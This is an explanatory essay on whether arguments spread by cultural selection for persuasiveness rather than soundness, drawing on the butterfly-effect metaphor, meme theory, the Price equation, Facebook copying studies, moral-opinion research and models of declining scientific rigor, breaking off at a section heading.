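# Whether arguments are culturally selected for persuasiveness rather than truth

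## What does it mean to say that an argument was selected for persuasiveness?

Cultural selection is the process by which some versions of an idea become more common because people believe, remember or repeat them more than others. This happens to arguments because people reword them when they retell them, and later listeners are likely to hear the versions that convinced earlier ones. After many retellings, an argument can be very persuasive even though nobody set out to make it so, and it can also be unsound. Scholars have discussed cultural selection since the 1970s, usually using tunes, fashions and religions as examples, but it is also relevant to any dispute that most people know secondhand, such as whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity.

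### The gull and the butterfly

Meteorology has a well-documented case. In the early 1960s Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be so unstable that two almost identical states eventually have little in common. Small errors in measuring today's weather would then spoil any detailed forecast far enough ahead. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* explains that this would be true even if every molecule of air obeyed strict cause and effect.

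Hilborn (2004), in *Sea gulls, butterflies, and grasshoppers*, traced the images used to present this argument. In 1963, Lorenz used a sea gull, repeating a colleague's remark that if the theory were correct, one flap of a gull's wings would change the weather forever. The butterfly became famous with the question in the title of his 1972 conference talk, whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Philip Merilees, the session's organizer, wrote the title while Lorenz was abroad. A senior colleague had told Merilees that titles needed to be intriguing because there was so much competition for the audience's attention. Merilees thought a butterfly might appeal more than a gull, and he liked the alliteration. In the talk itself, Lorenz put the question carefully, asking whether two weather situations that differ only by the immediate influence of one butterfly will generally,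 given enough time, come to differ by as much as a tornado.

Lorenz's title became better known than the question behind it. *The Butterfly Tempest Weather Bulletin*, a humorous web page, collects about forty retellings from books, newspapers and films. The butterfly is in Tokyo, Java or Venezuela, and the result is a hurricane in Florida, bad weather in Chicago, a typhoon in Taiwan or, in a John le Carré novel, an earthquake. Most of the retellings have the butterfly causing the disaster. Only a handful, one of them by the mathematician Ian Stewart, add that the same flap might equally prevent a storm. Leaving this out changes the conclusion. Lorenz was making a point about what forecasters cannot know, but the image now stands for the outsized effect of small actions, as Haghani (2025) observes in *The butterfly effect*. The Bulletin's compiler was looking for amusing examples, so the proportions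 are weak evidence, but the direction of the change is clear.

### Persuading, spreading and being right

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises someone gives as reasons for it. It is sound if the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. If the conclusion is only supposed to be probable, the premises must make it as probable as the arguer says. Variants are different versions of an argument that circulate for the same conclusion. If retelling changes the conclusion too, as it did with the butterfly, the result is strictly speaking a new argument.

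An argument's persuasiveness is how likely a hearer is to accept its conclusion, so it depends on the hearer as much as on the wording. Transmission occurs when a hearer passes the argument on, whether or not they believe it. Fitness, a term from biology, is the average number of new hearers each hearer passes the argument on to. The argument's audience grows if its fitness is above one, and the argument dies out if its fitness is below one.

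An argument was selected for persuasiveness if its present version is common because it convinced more hearers than its rivals did, and because convinced hearers passed it on more often than unconvinced ones. A version that people repeat because it is funny may be just as common, but its history gives no reason to expect it to be convincing.

Soundness, persuasiveness and transmission do not always go together in practice. In 1898 the physicist W. S. Franklin, reviewing a French treatise on mechanics, argued that detailed long-range weather prediction is impossible, since a grasshopper in Montana might turn a storm aside from Philadelphia to New York. Lorenz made the same point 65 years later. Yet Hilborn, who was tracing the origins of the butterfly image by 1989, heard of Franklin's review only in 2002. Franklin's vivid image did little to spread his argument, because few people would come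 across it in that review.

In the opposite case, people keep repeating an unsound inference. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett, for example, had people reproduce stories from memory, found large changes, and gained a reputation for having shown that memory is inherently unreliable. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that neither his experiments nor his theory supports that conclusion, and that Bartlett himself reported examples of impressively accurate recall.

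People can also spread an argument by ridiculing it. The Bulletin reprints the butterfly claim dozens of times to mock it, and a reader who had never seen the claim would come away knowing it by heart.

### Variation, inheritance and unequal spread

*Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990), sets out three conditions that selection requires, for ideas as well as organisms. There must be a continuing supply of different elements, the elements must copy themselves, and the number of copies must depend on how an element's features interact with its surroundings. For arguments, this means that people word the same case differently, that the next teller keeps at least some of the wording, and that some wordings reach more new hearers than others because of what is in them.

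All three can be measured, and the largest measurement comes from Facebook. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed 4,087 texts that users copied by hand into their own status updates between 2009 and 2011, before a share button made exact copying automatic. One was a short political argument: "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", followed by a similar line about going broke from illness and a request to post the text for the rest of the day.

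About 11% of the copies of this text introduced a change. Some users put "thinks that" in front, and others added what amounts to an extra premise, "We are only as strong as the weakest among us". The changes were heritable. After someone replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", those who copied from that person tended to keep the new wording, and the researchers could trace it through a family tree of copies.

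Some versions also spread more than others, partly for reasons unrelated to the merits of any argument. Across all the texts, versions with a challenge like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who..." averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 overall. Such a challenge raises a text's fitness without making it more persuasive, because it gives no reason to believe what the text says.

The version users posted also varied with their politics. Adamic and colleagues scored users' declared politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Those who posted the health care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version about people dying because "Obamacare rations their healthcare" averaged +0.96. The two versions used the same sentence frame to express opposite views of one reform, and each spread among people inclined to agree with it. Parodies about beer and zombies also spread.

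Popularity on its own, however, is poor evidence of selection. The researchers compared their data with the Yule process, a model in which every existing copy has the same chance of being copied next and a small fraction of copies contain a change. No version has an advantage in this model, yet when changes are rare, the share of versions that end up with exactly *y* copies is 1/(*y*(*y* + 1)). Half of all versions then have a single copy, while one in a hundred reaches a hundred copies or more, through luck and an early start. The Facebook texts mostly fit this pattern, and the researchers concluded that most variants were neutral but that some selection also occurred. Showing that an argument was selected for persuasiveness therefore requires evidence that its features helped it spread.

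The 11% figure also dates from when users copied and pasted posts. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that this makes little sense now that they can share a post with a click. Sharing a post this way doesn't change it, though arguments still vary when people explain them in conversation.

### From memes to content bias

The modern form of the idea goes back to the zoologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A meme is a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. Memes compete because human attention is scarce. Dawkins thought accurate copying was the weak point of the analogy with genes, since a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it, and he gave his own reworking of the biologist Robert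 Trivers's ideas as an example. He also warned that calling memes "selfish" is only a figure of speech for the fact that some leave more copies than others. Later writers added the term "memeplex" for a group of memes that spread together and support one another, such as a religious doctrine or a political ideology.

In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson took a more psychological approach to the subject by asking what makes a learner adopt one cultural variant over another. One of their answers was content bias, a tendency to adopt or pass on an idea because of its content rather than its source. Other biases favor ideas held by prestigious people or by the majority. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024), a paper on how organizations deceive themselves, illustrates content bias with two diagnoses of a failing project. "We just need to execute better" spreads easily. The diagnosis that the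 software's architecture needs several quarters of repair, with uncertain returns, doesn't spread beyond the meeting where somebody first offers it.

Some researchers in the field don't think selection is the main reason arguments change. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, contrasts the selection models with the anthropologist Dan Sperber's theory of cultural attraction, in which people reconstruct an idea each time they receive it and tend to change it in similar ways. On that account, the butterfly became the cause of the storm because many tellers independently simplified the claim in that way, and versions didn't need to compete. The two processes can produce the same result, although the Price equation, an identity from population biology, separates their contributions. The difference matters less than it seems to for someone deciding how far to trust a familiar argument,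 because neither process requires anyone to check whether the new version is true.

Dennett argued that replicators flourish by being good at replicating, for whatever reason. His clearest example is the conspiracy theory with a built-in reply to the objection that there is no evidence for it, namely that the conspirators are powerful enough to hide it. This reply protects the theory equally well whether or not a conspiracy exists.

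### Selection without a persuader

An argument can be selected for persuasiveness without anyone intending to make it persuasive. When an advertiser or a campaign manager tries a message on an audience and keeps what works, that person's intentions explain the message's features, but selection doesn't require such intentions. Blackmore's *The Power of the Meme Meme* quotes Dennett's description of evolution as a scheme for producing design "without the aid of Mind". The description fits an argument that a thousand sincere people have each made slightly more persuasive by forgetting the dull parts.

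In real cases, deliberate design and selection mix. Merilees chose the butterfly for its appeal, but nobody planned how retellers later changed it. Authors deliberately create some of the variants, and hearers who know nothing of the authors' plans determine which ones last. So even if everyone who passed an argument on believed it, that does not show that it persuades people because it is sound.

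Motivated reasoning differs from selection because it happens inside one person. Edge's *The Argumentative Theory* quotes the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber as saying that people "systematically strive for arguments that justify their beliefs or their actions". Selection works on a population, and it can operate even when hearers have no stake in the conclusion, if one version of an argument is easier to remember. But motivated hearers also exert strong selective pressure, as the two health care camps on Facebook suggest by each having reposted what suited it.

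Selection can also act on who hears a whole argument and who puts effort into making one. People who reject an early step of a long argument tend to stop listening, so those who know the whole of it mostly believe it. This effect is known as the filtering of hearers. People who think a danger is real may also spend years building the case for it, while those who think it is nonsense seldom have reason to write a book saying so. Either effect can bias what a newcomer hears, even if nobody changes the argument's wording.

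### A weak and a strong thesis

How worrying this is depends on how closely an argument's spread is tied to its truth. The weak form of the thesis is that the two are imperfectly correlated, so sound arguments tend to spread more, with many exceptions. The strong form is that spread is independent of truth, so an argument's spread is no evidence of whether it is sound.

Writers on memes conflate the strong and weak forms of the claim. McEntire states the strong form, calling transmission properties and truth value "independent variables", and attributes the view to Blackmore and to Dennett's later work. He supports it by observing that ideas come in all four combinations of true or false and catching or not, but this establishes only the weak form. If 30 of 50 sound arguments and 20 of 50 unsound ones catch on, all four combinations occur, yet 60% of the widespread arguments are sound. Independence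 would require sound and unsound arguments to catch on at the same rate. McEntire also thinks that in organizations, fitness is often negatively correlated with truth, but in his cases (Nokia, the Challenger launch, Wells Fargo), people risked their careers by reporting bad news.

Dennett's 1990 paper takes the weaker position. He denied any *necessary* connection between a meme's success and its value to us, which still allows a strong statistical one, and he added that good memes are by and large the good replicators too. He reasoned that people would not have survived unless they chose helpful ideas more often than chance. This is most convincing where a bad choice hurts the chooser, as with a false belief about which mushrooms are safe. It is much less convincing for arguments whose conclusions nobody can test soon. It also concerns helpful ideas, which need not be true.

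To distinguish the strong form of the thesis from the weak one, it would help to compare true claims with false ones, or sound arguments with unsound ones, that are otherwise alike. Examples of false claims that spread widely can't do this, because both forms predict them. If the true claims or sound arguments reliably persuade or spread better, even slightly, the strong form is wrong for that setting. The weak form is consistent with any advantage short of a perfect one, so the useful question is then how large the advantage is.

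## How can arguments become more persuasive when nobody designs them?

Suppose a resident wants her town to lower the speed limit on its main street. She tells her neighbors that the street has had five accidents in six years, three of them at one junction, and that a lower limit would probably have prevented some. One neighbor repeats only that there were five accidents in six years. Another remembers that one accident happened near the school, and tells people that drivers keep crashing where children cross. If the version about children convinces more people, and convinced people bring the subject up more often, it will eventually be the one most of the town knows, even though nobody lied or compared the versions to see which works best.

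The next retellers start from the version that did well, so later changes add to earlier ones. To estimate how fast this happens, suppose that only convinced hearers repeat the argument, that they all repeat it equally often, and that a round ends when everyone who has just heard it has had a chance to repeat it. In each round, the average persuasiveness of the circulating versions then rises by the variance in their persuasiveness divided by the average. If the versions convince 20% of hearers on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the first round adds 0.04²/0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, too small a change for anyone to notice. But if retelling keeps the versions as varied as they were, the average reaches about 27% after ten rounds and 35% after twenty-five. If retelling adds nothing new, the gains stop once nearly everyone has the most convincing of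 the original versions.

### The Price equation

Persuasiveness would rise in this way whether the versions became more accurate or less. To follow accuracy as well, one can use an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology and expected to apply to other kinds of selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains how it works for culture. Let T be the accuracy of a version, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let w be its fitness. From one round to the next:

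change in mean T = Cov(w, T) / mean w + E(w × ΔT) / mean w

The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(w, T) is the covariance of fitness and accuracy, which is positive if the more accurate versions gain more new hearers and negative if they gain fewer. Dividing by mean w converts numbers of new hearers into shares of the new audience.

The second term is the effect of retelling itself. ΔT is the accuracy a version gains or loses as it passes from one person to the next, and E is the average over all versions. The equation multiplies ΔT by w because a distortion matters more in a version that reaches many people. Frank's *Natural selection. III* (2011) makes the same point about organisms, where a parent with few offspring contributes little to the average change between parents and offspring.

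Suppose two versions of an argument start out equally common. The careful version has an accuracy of 0.9, and each hearer retells it to an average of 1.0 new people. The striking version has an accuracy of 0.6, and each hearer retells it to an average of 1.5 new people. Mean accuracy starts at 0.75, and mean fitness is 1.25. If people repeat each version exactly, the second term is zero. The covariance is −0.0375, which divided by 1.25 gives −0.03, so mean accuracy falls to 0.72 after one round.

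After ten rounds it is about 0.605. The careful version still reaches as many new people each round as it did at the start, and the people who tell it are as careful as ever. But the striking version now reaches about 58 times as many, so someone hearing the argument for the first time has less than a 2% chance of hearing the careful version.

The same process spreads the accurate version instead if hearers check what they hear and prefer to pass on what holds up. Suppose the careful version gets 1.2 retellings per hearer and the striking one 1.0. The covariance becomes positive, and mean accuracy rises to about 0.764 after one round and 0.86 after ten.

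Sloppy retelling can outweigh this benefit. If each version's accuracy drops by 0.02 every time someone passes it on, the second term is −0.02. Mean accuracy after the first round is then about 0.744, lower than at the start, even though hearers prefer the accurate version.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population in which one can count who learned what from whom. It divides a past change into parts but doesn't predict the next one, because fitness may differ in the next round. Nettle also warns that cultural influence is much harder to count than offspring. The terms are easiest to calculate in simulations. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), for example, tracks the selection term for the behavior of simulated harvesters but omits the transmission term.

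### Copying and reconstruction

Selection can accumulate improvements only if hearers keep enough of the version they heard. According to Sperber's theory of cultural attraction, people rebuild ideas instead of copying them, so they may not keep enough. Jansson uses the theory's term "attractors" for the forms toward which people rebuild ideas. In the extreme case, two people who heard different versions of the speed limit argument would both end up telling the version about children, so it would make no difference which version had spread better before.

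The usual reply is that the Price equation already allows for reconstruction in its second term, which covers changes between what one person tells and what the next person tells. Reconstruction doesn't have to reduce accuracy, either. A traffic engineer who hears the version about children might restore the missing detail about the junction.

However, the reply leaves open which term is larger. For genes, the second term is usually close to zero, so a trend toward better design is evidence of selection. Nettle ran three simulations to show why this inference fails for culture. Each had 1,000 singers in every generation, and each new singer learned from five singers in the previous generation. In the first simulation, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable.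 In the third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, but they lost more complexity in learning than their preference added. Over 20 generations, songs became simpler in all three, and the three graphs look almost identical. So if an argument has become simpler and more vivid over the years, that alone doesn't show that hearers selected the vivid version, and they may even have preferred the complicated one.

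Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, goes further and argues that selection can't explain culture at all. Organisms don't pass on most of the changes they acquire during their lives, which gives selection, a slow process, time to work. Ideas keep every change people make while thinking them over, and these changes can accumulate much faster than differences in spread. Gabora is right that culture differs from Darwin's theory in this way, but fast change from rethinking (the second term) doesn't reduce the effect of selection (the first term) to zero. If 50 people each thoroughly rework an argument and one version reaches a million people, that version's reach still determines what the public hears.

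Experiments have found both selection and change during retelling. In a transmission chain, each participant hears a story and retells it to exactly one other person. No version is retold more often than another, so selection is impossible, yet the stories still change quickly and in consistent directions. Nettle contrasts this design with a study by MacCallum and colleagues, in which listeners chose among computer-generated tunes and nobody had to remember or reproduce one. Only selection could push the tunes in a particular direction, and they still became more like human music. Eriksson and Coultas used one set of stories to measure separately which stories participants chose to read and how they altered them in retelling. Both the choices and the alterations increased the share of disgusting content.

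Other researchers have tested whether versions spread by selection or by drift, in which they become common by luck alone. Fay, Tamariz and colleagues (2014), in *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection*, reanalyzed an experiment in which people communicated concepts by drawing, without words. In each of four groups of eight, people changed partners until everyone had worked with everyone else. For "soap opera", one group's first drawings were a television, a shower, a heart, and a bar of soap with a musical note. People kept their own drawing until they saw the soap and note, then used only that one.

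With 16 concepts in each group, there were 64 such histories. Drift was enough to explain 28% of them, while 72% showed significant evidence of some bias in what people adopted. The evidence pointed to content bias in 37%. In many of the other cases, people were mainly sticking with their own signs, or the data couldn't separate the biases. This is good evidence that people can select better variants without a plan for the whole group. But a bad argument can keep convincing people for years, unlike a drawing that a partner can't understand, which fails immediately.

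### Moral arguments and public opinion

Pontus Strimling and three colleagues compared more than 40 years of opinion polls on 74 moral issues with the kinds of argument people use for each position. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, positions supported by arguments about fairness and harm gained ground, while those that depended on loyalty, authority, purity or religion tended to lose support across the political spectrum. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, grew quickly. It has fairness arguments in its favor, and the arguments against it are mostly about authority and purity.

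Moral argument theory, the theory behind this work, explains how conservatives can change their minds even if they find both sides' arguments equally convincing. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) model two kinds of people, liberals, who respond only to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and conservatives, who respond equally to all kinds. A position has an "argument advantage" if the arguments that everyone accepts favor it. A liberal who hears a case for the favored position switches to it with probability s, but one who already holds it switches away with the smaller probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. Conservatives switch with probability s in either direction.

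Liberals therefore drift toward the favored position. Conservatives then hear more arguments for it and fewer against it, so they drift toward it too. At each step the share of conservatives who hold the position changes by dsq(l − c), where d is the chance of hearing an argument, q is the proportion of liberals in the population, and l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position. The conservative share keeps rising as long as it is below the liberal share. Nobody in the model plans the outcome or sees more than one conversation at a time.

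To test the theory worldwide, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of 33 issues. They compared the answers with survey trends from 94 societies. The correlation between a position's argument advantage and its change in popularity was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.83. One clear exception was equal rights for legal immigrants, a position that lost support despite its large argument advantage. The researchers suggest that increased migration raised practical concerns, which their measure of moral arguments leaves out.

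A forecast is a harder test than a correlation with past trends. For *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) registered predictions based on the argument measure before the next wave of a large American survey came out. They got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 questions, against 50% for guessing. Their average squared error was 29.7, the same as for extending past trends, while predicting no change gave 32.7. The forecast covered only three years, and the pandemic had forced the survey to change its method. When the researchers used data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018, the argument measure had an error of 19.9, against 27.8 for past trends and 44.9 for no change.

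Some direct evidence also supports the theory's main assumption. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments about harm and fairness were generally more persuasive than other arguments, especially among liberals.

This work makes it likely that the persuasiveness of the available arguments influences which moral positions spread. It doesn't show that the arguments became more persuasive over the decades, because the theory treats them as fixed. Growing prosperity may also have made people care more about individual rights, although Strimling and colleagues know of no rival theory that explains why opinion moved faster on some issues than on others.

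### Honest laboratories and false findings

Science is supposed to have a large proportion of hearers who check claims, so it is a useful place to look for selection that reduces accuracy. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modeled 100 laboratories that never cheat. One in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true, and journals publish only positive results. Putting more effort into rigor lowers a lab's rate of false positives but slows its work. Labs with more publications are more likely to produce new labs, which inherit their methods with small random changes.

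The model's false positive rate is W/(1 + (1 − W)e), where W is the chance of detecting a true effect and e is effort, which runs from 1 to 100. The labs start with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. Because true hypotheses are rare, about 36% of their published findings are false. When the researchers held W constant and let effort evolve, it declined steadily. At the minimum, e = 1, the false positive rate is 67%, and 88% of published findings are false. A lab at that level publishes nearly nine times as many papers as one at the starting level, so its methods spread.

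Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, with labs repeating one another's studies. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the reward for a new finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly, because some careless labs always escaped detection and outperformed everyone else.

An independent team rebuilt the model from its written description. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the main result and found a coding error in the part where labs can evolve to do more replications. In the corrected version, nearly all labs switch to replications for a while because journals in the model always accept them. But they put less and less effort into these replications, and eventually return to new hypotheses once careless work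 on those is rewarded more.

The real-world evidence is weaker than the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists, from papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power for small effects was only 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement, although methodologists had been complaining about low power since 1962. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would scientists knowingly choosing quick studies to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath think both happen and say the evidence can't show how much each contributes.

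The result also depends on what effort is assumed to improve. In Stewart and Plotkin's *The natural selection of good science* (2020), effort helps a lab choose better hypotheses as well as test them more strictly. If careless labs pick hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true and careful ones can reach up to 25%, effort rises and false positives stay rare, because careless labs have fewer true effects to find and so publish less. If every lab gets the 25% hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapses again. Rigor survives in this model because it helps labs publish. Low effort and frequent false positives remain possible if the population starts with too little effort.

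### When people choose on purpose

People who spread arguments often pay attention to what works. The anthropologist Manvir Singh calls it "subjective selection" when people knowingly keep practices they think serve their goals. A healer might keep a remedy because patients recovered after taking it, even if the illness would have passed anyway. The resident with the speed limit campaign would do something similar if, after a dozen conversations, she dropped the lines people shrugged at and opened with the one they nodded at.

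The Price equation already covers this, since w counts retellings whatever the reasons for them. But this kind of selection isn't blind in the way that a mutation's success is. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, combines selection with cultural attraction and uses a case study to argue that human agency is important for cumulative cultural adaptation. The resident, however, can see a nod but not whether a lower limit would have prevented the accidents. Her choices therefore make the argument more persuasive, but more accurate only to the extent that her listeners respond to accuracy. She may sincerely think she is just finding the clearest way to say something true.

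In organizations, people sometimes pass on a message they know is inaccurate. McEntire uses the term "dysmemic pressure" for selection that favors ideas and practices that benefit individual members but make the organization less able to adapt. He proposes that this pressure increases with the gap between individual and collective interests, the ease of spreading a message, and the difficulty of verifying it. For the gap in interests, he draws on a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In that model, an informed sender's messages become less precise as the sender's interests diverge from the receiver's, until they carry no information and the receiver sensibly ignores them. For example, an engineer has a reason to report that everything is on track if the manager who reads the status report also writes the engineer's performance review. McEntire calls his formula a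 heuristic, and it can't be used to calculate how strong the pressure is in a particular company.

The difficulty of checking an argument also matters outside organizations, because it affects how many hearers check before repeating it. In the earlier example of the careful and striking versions, suppose hearers who check retell the careful version 1.2 times and the striking one 1.0 times, while the rest still retell them 1.0 and 1.5 times. Mean accuracy then rises only if more than 71% of hearers check. If those who check refuse to repeat the striking version, the threshold falls to 29%. So a minority of careful people can reverse the direction of selection if they stop repeating what fails the check, but they have to be a large majority if they only repeat it a little less.

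Real conversations are more complicated than this because hearers answer back. Nettle points out that two people who argue over several days influence each other, so it is unclear whose version descends from whose, and counting new hearers no longer measures fitness. He gives the example of a populist policy that sounds appealing at first but proves unconvincing under sustained argument. How common it becomes depends on how many people it attracts and how many later abandon it, and therefore on how much public talk is reasoned conversation rather than sound bites.

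## Which features help an argument spread?

An argument gains new hearers through the people it convinces and also through the people it doesn't. Let p be its persuasiveness, b the average number of new people each convinced hearer tells, and u the average number each unconvinced hearer tells. Its fitness is then:

w = pb + (1 − p)u

Suppose an argument convinces 30% of its hearers, each convinced hearer tells two new people, and 20% of the unconvinced tell one. The argument's fitness, meaning the average number of new people each hearer tells, is 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74, so the audience shrinks. If someone adds a detail so outrageous that 60% of the unconvinced repeat the argument to one person to complain about it, fitness rises to 0.6 + 0.42 = 1.02 and the audience grows, although the argument is no more convincing.

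Experiments on content bias mostly measure what people notice, remember or share, and only sometimes what they believe. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, sorts them by whether people are choosing what to read, recalling it, or choosing what to pass on. A feature can help in one phase and make no difference in another. For example, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier found that people were more willing to share arguments for vaccination when they were framed positively, but didn't remember them any better.

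The largest body of evidence on what convinces people in real arguments comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user marks any reply that changed their mind. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, analyzed 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies, of which about 1% had changed someone's view. They used word patterns to sort the replies into six kinds of argument. Replies about personal experience and replies about causes and examples did well. Replies that attacked a point as irrelevant or as a mistaken assumption were 42% less likely to change a view than replies about causes and examples, and they did badly on topics as different as gun control and religion.

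This difference has little to do with soundness. One person's experience is weak evidence about most public questions, while pointing out a mistaken assumption is often the right response to an unsound argument. But users chose which kind of argument to make and whom to answer, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the arguments.

### Threats and bad news

Ignoring a true warning usually does more harm than heeding a false one, which may be why people notice threats quickly and remember them well. Stubbersfield also cites experiments in which people believed statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits, and judged sources of threatening information to be more competent.

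Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how a warning changes in conversation. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles for and against triclosan, a common antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan freely with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

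Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all three distorted. The chains also ended on different subjects, such as breast-feeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

Reassuring sentences disappeared faster than alarming ones. By the tenth position, about 11% of the reassuring sentences and 24% of the alarming ones remained, according to the researchers' fitted curves. A message that began with equal numbers of each would by then be 69% alarming.

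However, these participants were already wary of chemicals in food and cosmetics before they heard anything about triclosan, with an average concern of about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who ended up more worried tended to pass on a more alarming message than they had received. In the researchers' simulations, the same process makes a neutral message reassuring if the people in the chain are unconcerned. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people shift a message toward their existing views when they retell it than that retelling always makes a message more alarming.

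It is also less clear that the participants themselves became more worried. Their concern moved about 45% of the way toward the slant of what they heard. But on the fitted line, concern was 0.14 lower afterward for someone who heard a message exactly as negative as their earlier attitude. The two answers aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier question was about chemicals in general.

A made-up story avoids some of these problems because nobody has an opinion about it in advance. Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, had 92 chains of four people retell a story containing good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became steadily more negative. Anxious participants didn't show a stronger bias, though the researchers had expected them to. In a follow-up to the triclosan study with 146 people,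 Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found that stress before the task led to a smaller rise in concern. The preference for bad news therefore doesn't seem to depend on the tellers being anxious or stressed.

The evidence is more mixed when people choose what to share. Stubbersfield describes one experiment in which people shared information about threats most, and another in which they chose positive stories for strangers and preferred negative ones only for friends. In a third, negative content had no advantage when the receiver was present. People seem to take into account that bringing bad news can make a bad impression.

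False reassurances can spread faster than true warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants in a game could send their neighbors safe or danger signals, and one participant might know that a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports that this can change with experience. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds.

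### Claims that would matter if true

Someone who hears that a local bank is about to fail may doubt it and still tell a friend who has savings there. Altay, de Araujo and Mercier call the quality that makes such a claim worth repeating "interestingness-if-true". In three experiments, 904 participants rated the accuracy of true and fake news items, how interesting each would be if true, and their own willingness to share it. Both accuracy and interest if true made people more willing to share. Participants thought the fake items were less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true.

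It can be sensible to share a claim that is probably false if it would matter a lot if true. Suppose the value of telling someone a claim is the probability that it's true multiplied by how much it would matter. A claim with an 80% chance of being true and an importance of 1 then scores 0.8, while one with a 10% chance and an importance of 20 scores 2. A friend is better off hearing the second claim, as long as they also hear that its probability is 10%. This becomes a problem when the friend repeats the claim without the probability.

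Even careful people share claims they aren't sure of. *No one is immune to misinformation* reports a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, 31% of whom had shared something they later found to be false. Asked why they had shared claims they were unsure about, 37% said the claim seemed interesting and 38% said they wanted a second opinion, though asking for one still spreads the claim to another person.

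How much a claim would matter if true isn't evidence of whether it is true. But it gives an advantage to people who make things up, because they can invent a claim as important as they like, while people who report events are limited to what happened. This advantage has limits because a surprising claim isn't necessarily an interesting one. In the two controlled experiments in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, people preferred to share information that fit their existing beliefs, and making information more novel didn't make them share it more. An important claim probably spreads best among people who already half expect it.

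### Reasons for what people already want to believe

People can't decide to believe something just because it would be pleasant or useful. They first need reasons that look like evidence. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, Williams (2022) argues that when many people want to believe the same thing, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying those reasons. He defines a rationalization as information created or selected to support a belief people want to hold for reasons unrelated to its truth. Loyalty to a party or nation often creates demand for rationalizations, and a wish to relieve an inner conflict can too.

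Competition then improves the reasons on offer, because audiences go to the suppliers whose reasons work best. Neither side needs to recognize this as an exchange. When new evidence threatens the belief, demand for reasons rises and more people work on a reply. Williams compares the suppliers to defense lawyers, who differ in how skillfully they select information that favors a client. If he is right, a popular conclusion can have an excellent case behind it because demand attracts skilled advocates, much as a rich defendant can hire good lawyers.

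His main example is American political media. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the political slant of newspapers followed the politics of their readers. Once they accounted for geography and readers' preferences, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two chosen at random. Cable television followed its audience too. Fox News appealed to conservatives and increased its regular audience by about half between 2000 and 2004, and in 2006 MSNBC gave up centrist coverage to attract liberals.

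One objection is that people may choose sources they agree with because they sincerely consider them more reliable. Williams accepts that this explains some of the pattern, but he points out that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which would be odd if they only wanted accurate information. He also cites evidence that party supporters who learn from fact-checkers that a favorable claim is false don't support the party any less, which suggests that the claim was never the reason for their support.

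A rationalization doesn't have to be false, and it is useless to anyone who can see that it's false. Suppliers of rationalizations therefore rely mostly on choosing which facts to include and emphasize. Newspapers with Democratic readers, for example, give more space to Republican scandals, and newspapers with Republican readers do the opposite. A reader could find no factual errors in such a paper and still come away with a distorted picture. The federal deficit more than halved during Bill Clinton's first term as president, yet moderately well-informed Republicans were more mistaken about it than the least informed ones.

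Williams calls his account speculative and offers no mathematical model of these markets. The newspaper results show that audiences influence the slant of what they read, but not how much competition improves particular arguments.

### Replies that protect an argument

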